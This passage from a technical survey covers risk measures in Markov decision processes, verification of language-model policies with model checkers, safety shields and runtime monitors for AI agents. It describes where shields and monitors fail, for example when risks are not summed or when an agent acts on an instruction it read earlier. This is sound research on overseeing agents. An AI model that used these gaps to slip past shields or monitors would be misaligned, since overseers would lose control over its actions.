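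*Multiplicative Rewards in Markovian Models* (Baier, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025) studies the products directly. If every policy is certain to end and the factors are given as fractions, an algorithm can compute the best expected product in polynomial time. Otherwise, it may have to compare numbers such as $2^a 3^b$ and $5^c$ with very large exponents, which nobody knows how to do in polynomial time without assuming further conjectures. In one example, a plant population grows by 30 per cent in good years and shrinks by 25 per cent in bad ones, and both are equally likely. Its expected size after 100 years is about 12 times the original. But a good year and a bad year together multiply the population by 0.975, so after 50 of each it is at 28 per cent of its original size, and in the long run it dies out with probability 1.

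According to *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), under fairly general assumptions, entropic risk and its limiting cases are the only measures that depend solely on the distribution of the total cost and still allow step-by-step planning. One can apply another measure, such as CVaR, afresh at every step, but the result is no longer the CVaR of the total cost. Discounting complicates planning even with entropic risk. Because later costs count for less, the agent in effect becomes less cautious over time, and its best policy may change with the step number. The recursive version in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a best policy that stays the same at every step, but it doesn't measure the entropic risk of the discounted total.

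Under partial observation, a deadline again makes these problems decidable. Latha and colleagues prove this for thresholds on CVaR, entropic risk and the mean minus a variance penalty, even when the transition probabilities are uncertain. With discounting instead of a deadline, an algorithm can approximate the best value of each measure.

### Probabilities given a rare event

An inspector may want to know how likely a crash is if a tyre fails, under the worst policy. Suppose one policy drives through the city, where a tyre fails with probability 0.001 and a crash then follows with probability 0.1. Another policy takes the motorway, where a tyre fails with probability 0.0001 and a crash then follows with probability 0.5. The highest conditional probability is 0.5. Dividing the highest probability of a failure with a crash, 0.0001, by the highest probability of a failure, 0.001, gives 0.1,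 which is wrong because the division has to be done for each policy before taking the maximum.

The established polynomial-time method sends every run that can no longer have a tyre failure back to the start, then computes an ordinary reachability probability. On the motorway, this means 10,000 attempts per failure on average, and value iteration converges slowly on such loops. Češka, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Computation of Conditional Probabilities in MDPs and Markov Chain Families*, avoid the loops. To test whether the conditional probability can exceed $\lambda$, they check whether some policy makes

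$$\Pr[\text{crash and failure}] - \lambda \Pr[\text{failure}]$$

positive. For $\lambda = 0.3$, the difference is −0.0002 in the city and 0.00002 on the motorway, so it can. The difference is an ordinary expected reward, and for MDPs without cycles the test takes linear time. Repeating it for different $\lambda$ finds the highest conditional probability. On some benchmarks, this was several orders of magnitude faster than the older method. Conditional expected costs are much harder, and their threshold problem is PSPACE-complete even without cycles.

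### How many runs it takes to rule out a rare failure

If there is no model, only testing remains. A policy that fails with probability $q$ passes $n$ independent runs without a failure with probability $(1-q)^n$. To rule out a failure rate above one in a million with 95 per cent confidence, this must be at most 0.05 for $q = 10^{-6}$, so

$$n \ge \frac{\ln 20}{10^{-6}} \approx 3.0 \text{ million}.$$

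If each run takes an hour, the test takes about 340 years, or four months with 1,000 vehicles. A test planned to allow one failure would need 4.7 million runs. An engineer who tests 1,000 candidate policies and wants 95 per cent confidence in all those that pass needs 9.9 million runs per policy. The runs also have to resemble those in deployment.

Even a test with no failures doesn't limit how bad a failure might be. A policy whose loss is 50 million with probability one in a million, and 1 otherwise, has a mean loss of about 51. But the average loss over 10,000 test runs would be exactly 1 with probability 0.99. Bounding the mean or CVaR from samples therefore requires a known upper limit on the loss.

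Estimating entropic risk from samples is hard for the same reason. For policy A with $\theta = 0.2$, the 1 per cent of runs with a cost of 50 contribute more than 99 per cent of $\mathbb{E}[e^{\theta X}]$, so a sample without any of them gives an estimate that is far too low. Accordingly, *Tight Sample Complexity Bounds for Entropic Best Policy Identification* (2026) states its lower bound on the number of samples in terms of the largest achievable reward.

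A model can greatly reduce the amount of testing. Suppose a failure requires two independent faults. If each component completes about 3,700 trials without a fault, we can conclude with 95 per cent confidence overall that each fault has probability at most 0.001. The probability of both occurring together is then at most one in a million, and showing this takes about 7,400 trials instead of three million. But this depends on the faults being independent. If one cause, such as cold weather, can produce both, the true failure rate could be close to one in a thousand, and testing the components separately wouldn't reveal it.

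## What do these limits imply for certifying advanced AI agents?

Researchers have used model checkers to verify language models that act in small simulated worlds, where the policy is fixed and someone has written down every transition probability. An agent that browses the web and keeps learning meets neither condition. Certifying such an agent requires restricting what it can do or relying on assumptions about the world that are hard to check.

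### A language model as a policy

Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, turned language models into policies with two small programs, one that describes the current state in a prompt and one that reads an action from the answer, or uses a default action if it can't find one. Starting from the initial state, their tool prompts the language model for an action, adds only the states that this action can lead to, and repeats the process for each new state. This builds the reachable part of the induced Markov chain, which the model checker Storm then uses to compute the probability being checked. The method doesn't use the language model's internals, so it doesn't depend on the model's size or design.

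Five small open models were tested on three tasks. In the first, a taxi must not run out of fuel, and in the second, a trader must not go bankrupt. In the third, Frozen Lake, an agent must avoid four holes on a 4×4 grid of slippery ice, where each move goes in the intended direction a third of the time and sideways otherwise. The table gives the probability of failure, with the number of reachable states in brackets. The last row gives the results for a policy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

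| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into a hole | Trader goes bankrupt |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (1.5B) | 0 (6) | 0.98 (17) | no result in 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 1 (11) | 0.97 (17) | 0.15 (691) |
| Gemma 3n (E4B) | 1 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (48) |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0 (11) | 0.96 (17) | 0 (94) |
| Mistral (7B) | 1 (11) | 0 (4) | 0 (48) |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252) | 0.18 (14) | 0 (130) |

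Mistral's 0 on Frozen Lake probably doesn't show skill. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, exactly what always answering "up" would produce. The paper reports only the counts, so this explanation is an inference, but an agent following that policy would slide back and forth along the top row forever, never falling in or reaching the goal. Similarly, a model could score perfectly on the taxi task without completing a single job, because the prompt mentioned the fuel and the gas station but no passengers.

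Most of the computing time was spent waiting for answers. DeepSeek-R1, which generates long reasoning before each answer, took more than four hours for the 17 states of Frozen Lake.

The results hold for a language model combined with one exact prompt, one parser and one random seed. The parser had to replace two of DeepSeek-R1's answers in the taxi task, so part of the verified behaviour wasn't the model's own. Language models normally draw each word at random, but Gross and colleagues fixed the seed so that the same prompt always produced the same answer. A product that samples afresh each time follows a randomised policy instead. One can verify such a policy by weighting each action with its probability, as *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes for randomised policies without memory, but the software that ran the language models didn't provide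 these probabilities.

### Letting the language model write the policy

A year later, Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, used two much stronger models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K3.1 Pro, in a different way. The language model no longer chooses the actions. It reads a description of the task and writes out all the weights of a small neural network, which then acts in its place. This is possible because simple neurons can express rules exactly. For a whole number $f$, the expression

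$$\max(0, f-3) - \max(0, f-4)$$

is 1 if $f$ is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, so two neurons can test whether a taxi has at least four units of fuel. Later neurons combine such tests into rules for choosing actions.

In all 18 runs on Frozen Lake and on harder versions of the other two tasks, the network achieved the highest probability possible for any policy. On Frozen Lake, the highest probability of reaching the goal is 0.822, so the reinforcement learning policy in the table, which had a 0.18 risk of falling in, was probably close to optimal too. The models had up to about 14,600 states, but each run needed only a few calls to the language model instead of one per state. The finished network also gives the same answer every time, whereas Gross warns that cloud services may answer the same prompt differently even at temperature 0, the setting that always selects the most likely next word.

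The underlying tool, COOL-MC, also checks policies from reinforcement learning. *COOL-MC* (2026) applies the tool to maintaining a network of bridges. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) examined a policy for treating sepsis in a model derived from about 17,000 patient records. The policy relied mainly on earlier doses rather than on how the patient's condition was changing, a weakness that standard evaluation had not revealed.

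### Does undecidability rule out certification?

*The Verification Gap* argues that universally verifying the safety of general-purpose AI is impossible. It cites Rice's theorem, which implies that if a question about what a program computes has different answers for different programs, no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. The POMDP results support this conclusion if "universally" means that one method must give the right answer for every agent.

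Certification rarely needs a method that can decide whether any given agent is safe. An inspector can require the developer to supply a proof of safety and reject any agent without one. This rejects some safe agents because nobody can prove they are safe, but it never approves an unsafe one as long as the proofs and the model behind them are right. Undecidability becomes an obstacle if the inspector must approve every safe agent or judge an agent whose developer won't cooperate.

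*The Verification Gap* also claims that an effective safety check must be as complex as the system it oversees. The vehicle from the first section is a counterexample. No policy makes it crash with probability above 0.059. A linear program with one unknown proves this for every policy, even one from a language model with a trillion parameters, because the proof depends only on which actions are available. But the bound weakens as the agent is given more actions. If one available action leads straight to a crash, the bound is 1, and the inspector has to examine the policy or block the action.

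### Agents that learn, remember and use tools

Checking one policy is much easier than searching all of them, but the result holds only until the policy changes. An agent that keeps learning has a new policy after every update, and an update that looks like an improvement can invalidate a guarantee. In one of Gross's runs, a taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger on less than four units of fuel. The first network did so with probability 1. The language model then edited the network to match a list of optimal actions. This raised the share of states in which the network chose an optimal action from 37.9 to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of meeting the requirement fell to 0. The new network still chose a wrong action in up to 110 states, and a single wrong action on the taxi's route can be enough to violate the requirement. The language model repaired the network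 after one round of feedback from Storm.

Every update therefore needs a new check before deployment. This may be practical for monthly releases, but hardly for an agent that changes its weights or notes after each task.

Checking an agent takes more computation when it has a long memory. The language models in the 2025 study received only the current state. If a model also received the history of its run, the chain would need a separate state for every history. Each move on Frozen Lake has up to three outcomes, so 20 moves can produce about 3.5 billion histories. At a tenth of a second per answer, roughly the fastest speed in the study, querying the model on all of them would take 11 years.

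Tools can remove the advantage. An agent that writes files and runs code can use the computer as its memory, so deciding whether it ever takes a harmful action can be as hard as deciding what an arbitrary program does. That problem is undecidable with unlimited storage and PSPACE-hard with limited storage. This follows from the earlier results on compactly described controllers. None of the studies above verified an agent with tools or long memory.

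### How a shield works

A shield is a program between the agent and the environment that blocks or replaces any action whose computed risk is too high, so nobody has to check the agent's policy. The agent can learn, remember and use tools without invalidating the guarantee, as long as every relevant action passes through the shield.

Let $V(s)$ be the lowest probability of a crash that any policy can achieve from state $s$, and $Q(s,a)$ the lowest that remains possible after taking action $a$. The difference $Q(s,a) - V(s)$ is the extra risk of choosing $a$. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, describe an "optimistic" shield that keeps a running total of this extra risk,

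$$\sum_k \Pr(h_k)\,\big[Q(s_k,a_k) - V(s_k)\big],$$

where $\Pr(h_k)$ is the probability of the history up to step $k$. The shield blocks an action if it would push the total above the permitted crash probability minus $V$ at the start.

Suppose the vehicle may crash with probability at most 0.055. Always driving slowly leads to a crash with probability 0.0196, which leaves 0.0354 for riskier moves. A fast first move adds 0.0333, so the shield allows it, and 0.0021 remains. If the vehicle returns to Start, which happens with probability 0.15, a second fast move would add $0.15 \times 0.0333 = 0.005$, so the shield makes the vehicle drive slowly. If it is still at Start after two slow moves, the shield allows another fast one, because so few runs get this far that the move adds only 0.0012.

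In this example only one history can continue at each step, so the shield keeps the total risk within the limit. With more branches, a shield of this kind can fail. Suppose a robot enters one of two rooms at random, and each room offers a harmless action and one that is certain to cause an accident. The accident probability must not exceed 0.5. A robot that takes the dangerous action in either room alone is acceptable, but one that takes it in both is certain to have an accident. The shield has information only about the room the robot is in, not about what the robot would have done in the other. Heck and colleagues use an example of this form to prove that, in general, no shield can both guarantee the limit and leave every safe policy unchanged.

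A shield can guarantee safety by fixing in advance which risky actions are allowed, and adding an action to this list only if the worst policy the list would then permit still meets the safety limit. The list must not change during a run. For example, if each run enters one of two rooms, and each room has a dangerous action, a shield that changed its list mid-run could allow the action in whichever room the agent entered. Every run could then include a dangerous action, which might exceed the limit.

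*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) proves that its shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe one. This does not contradict the impossibility result, because the agent must also declare how it divides its remaining risk budget among the possible next states. The robot could assign a budget of 1 to room 1 and 0 to room 2, which average 0.5. This declaration gives the shield the information it needs about the other branch.

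### What shields cost

The shield needs $V$ for every state, which means solving one MDP in advance. For the models that Heck and colleagues tested, which had up to 87,000 states, this took less than a second. Their safe shield that learns between runs then handled at least 700 decisions per second and used less than 500 megabytes of memory. Under partial observation, computing $V$ takes far longer, but Bertrand and colleagues' algorithm for the highest probability of staying safe can still approximate it.

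The greater drawback is that the shield restricts the agent's choices. In a delivery task, an agent trained without regard to safety crashed its drone with probability 0.24. With the crash probability limited to 0.05, the learning shield reduced it to 0.049 but allowed only a quarter of the agent's choices.

Simpler shields interfere less but may guarantee nothing. A common type compares each action only with the safest alternative at that moment and doesn't add up the risks. In a power management task with a limit of 0.01, one such shield blocked no actions, and the agent still reached a bad state with probability 0.479.

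### Who supplies the model of the environment?

All these guarantees hold for a model, and they may not carry over to a world that differs from it even slightly. Gross took six networks that were certain to complete two taxi jobs and tested them with a third job. Four completed it with probability 1 and two with probability 0. The original certificates were correct, but they covered only a model that ended after the second job.

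Engineers can write or estimate the model for a designed system or a repeated physical process. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues observe that the exact probabilities are seldom known in practice. They learn a range for each from samples and build the shield for the worst case, so its guarantee holds with a stated confidence. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates the model while the agent is still training. Researchers can sometimes model human behaviour too. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention Markov chains learned from the logs of an app with thousands of users.

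The open internet is harder to model because the state would have to include web pages, other people's intentions and other AI agents. Attackers also adapt, so past attack rates don't bound future ones. None of the studies above includes such a model.

It is sometimes possible to prove a limit on the harm an agent can do without modeling its whole environment, by assuming the worst about everything outside the agent's permissions. If an agent can spend money only through an account with a $100 limit, it can't spend more than $100, whatever it reads online. The proof needs a model of the account but not of the web. This reasoning suits harms that have to pass through a narrow interface. It doesn't help with a false but persuasive message, because the harm depends on how readers react.

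### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes making a world model an explicit part of every safety claim. A developer would supply this model, a safety specification and a verifier. The verifier would prove that the AI system meets the specification in the world model, or compute a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation. The world model should cover all future effects relevant to the specification, overestimating them if feasible, but it needn't describe anything else.

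Zac Hatfield-Dodds objects in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather put the effort into identifying specific threats directly. Other critics point out that engineers proved properties of the Perseverance Mars lander's onboard software, but not that the landing would succeed.

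*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by a co-author of the proposal, concedes that the guarantees concern a model but argues that the model has to be sound rather than exact. For instance, it may state only that a temperature stays below 50 degrees. A monitor can also compare the model's predictions with what happens and hand control to a simpler backup system if they differ. The verifier then has to prove only that the backup could still take over safely after the next few steps, which is much easier than proving that the main system is safe forever.

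Using bounds removes the need for exact values, but someone still has to establish that the true values lie within them. Sampling can provide evidence of this for a repeated process, but there is no comparable sample for a new kind of attack. Bounds wide enough to include every possible attack may leave the agent with almost no permitted actions. The backup system also has to be able to prevent the harm. It can often stop a robot safely, but it can't retract a password that an agent has already published.

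*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) tested a related kind of monitor on a simulated household agent that runs on the language model GPT-4o-mini. The monitor reduces each situation to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. It estimates a Markov chain over these facts from 30 recorded runs per task, and intervenes when the estimated probability of staying safe falls below a threshold.

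| Intervention | Unsafe outcomes | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop the agent below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop the agent below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn the agent below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented most accidents but also most of the work. Warnings preserved more of the work, although an agent that responds to warnings no longer behaves as it did in the recorded runs. In simulated driving, the longest advance warning was 38.66 seconds, at a threshold that also caused an alarm in every safe scenario. At a threshold that caused no false alarms, the longest warning was 15.84 seconds.

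Wang and colleagues state that 30 runs are too few for a formal guarantee. For the stronger of the two guarantees they consider, they calculate that estimating probabilities in the household tasks to within 0.1 with 95 per cent confidence would take between 530 and 100,000 runs. Even that guarantee assumes that the agent's future depends only on the recorded facts. An agent that acts on an instruction it read an hour earlier violates this assumption, unless the instruction is among the recorded facts.
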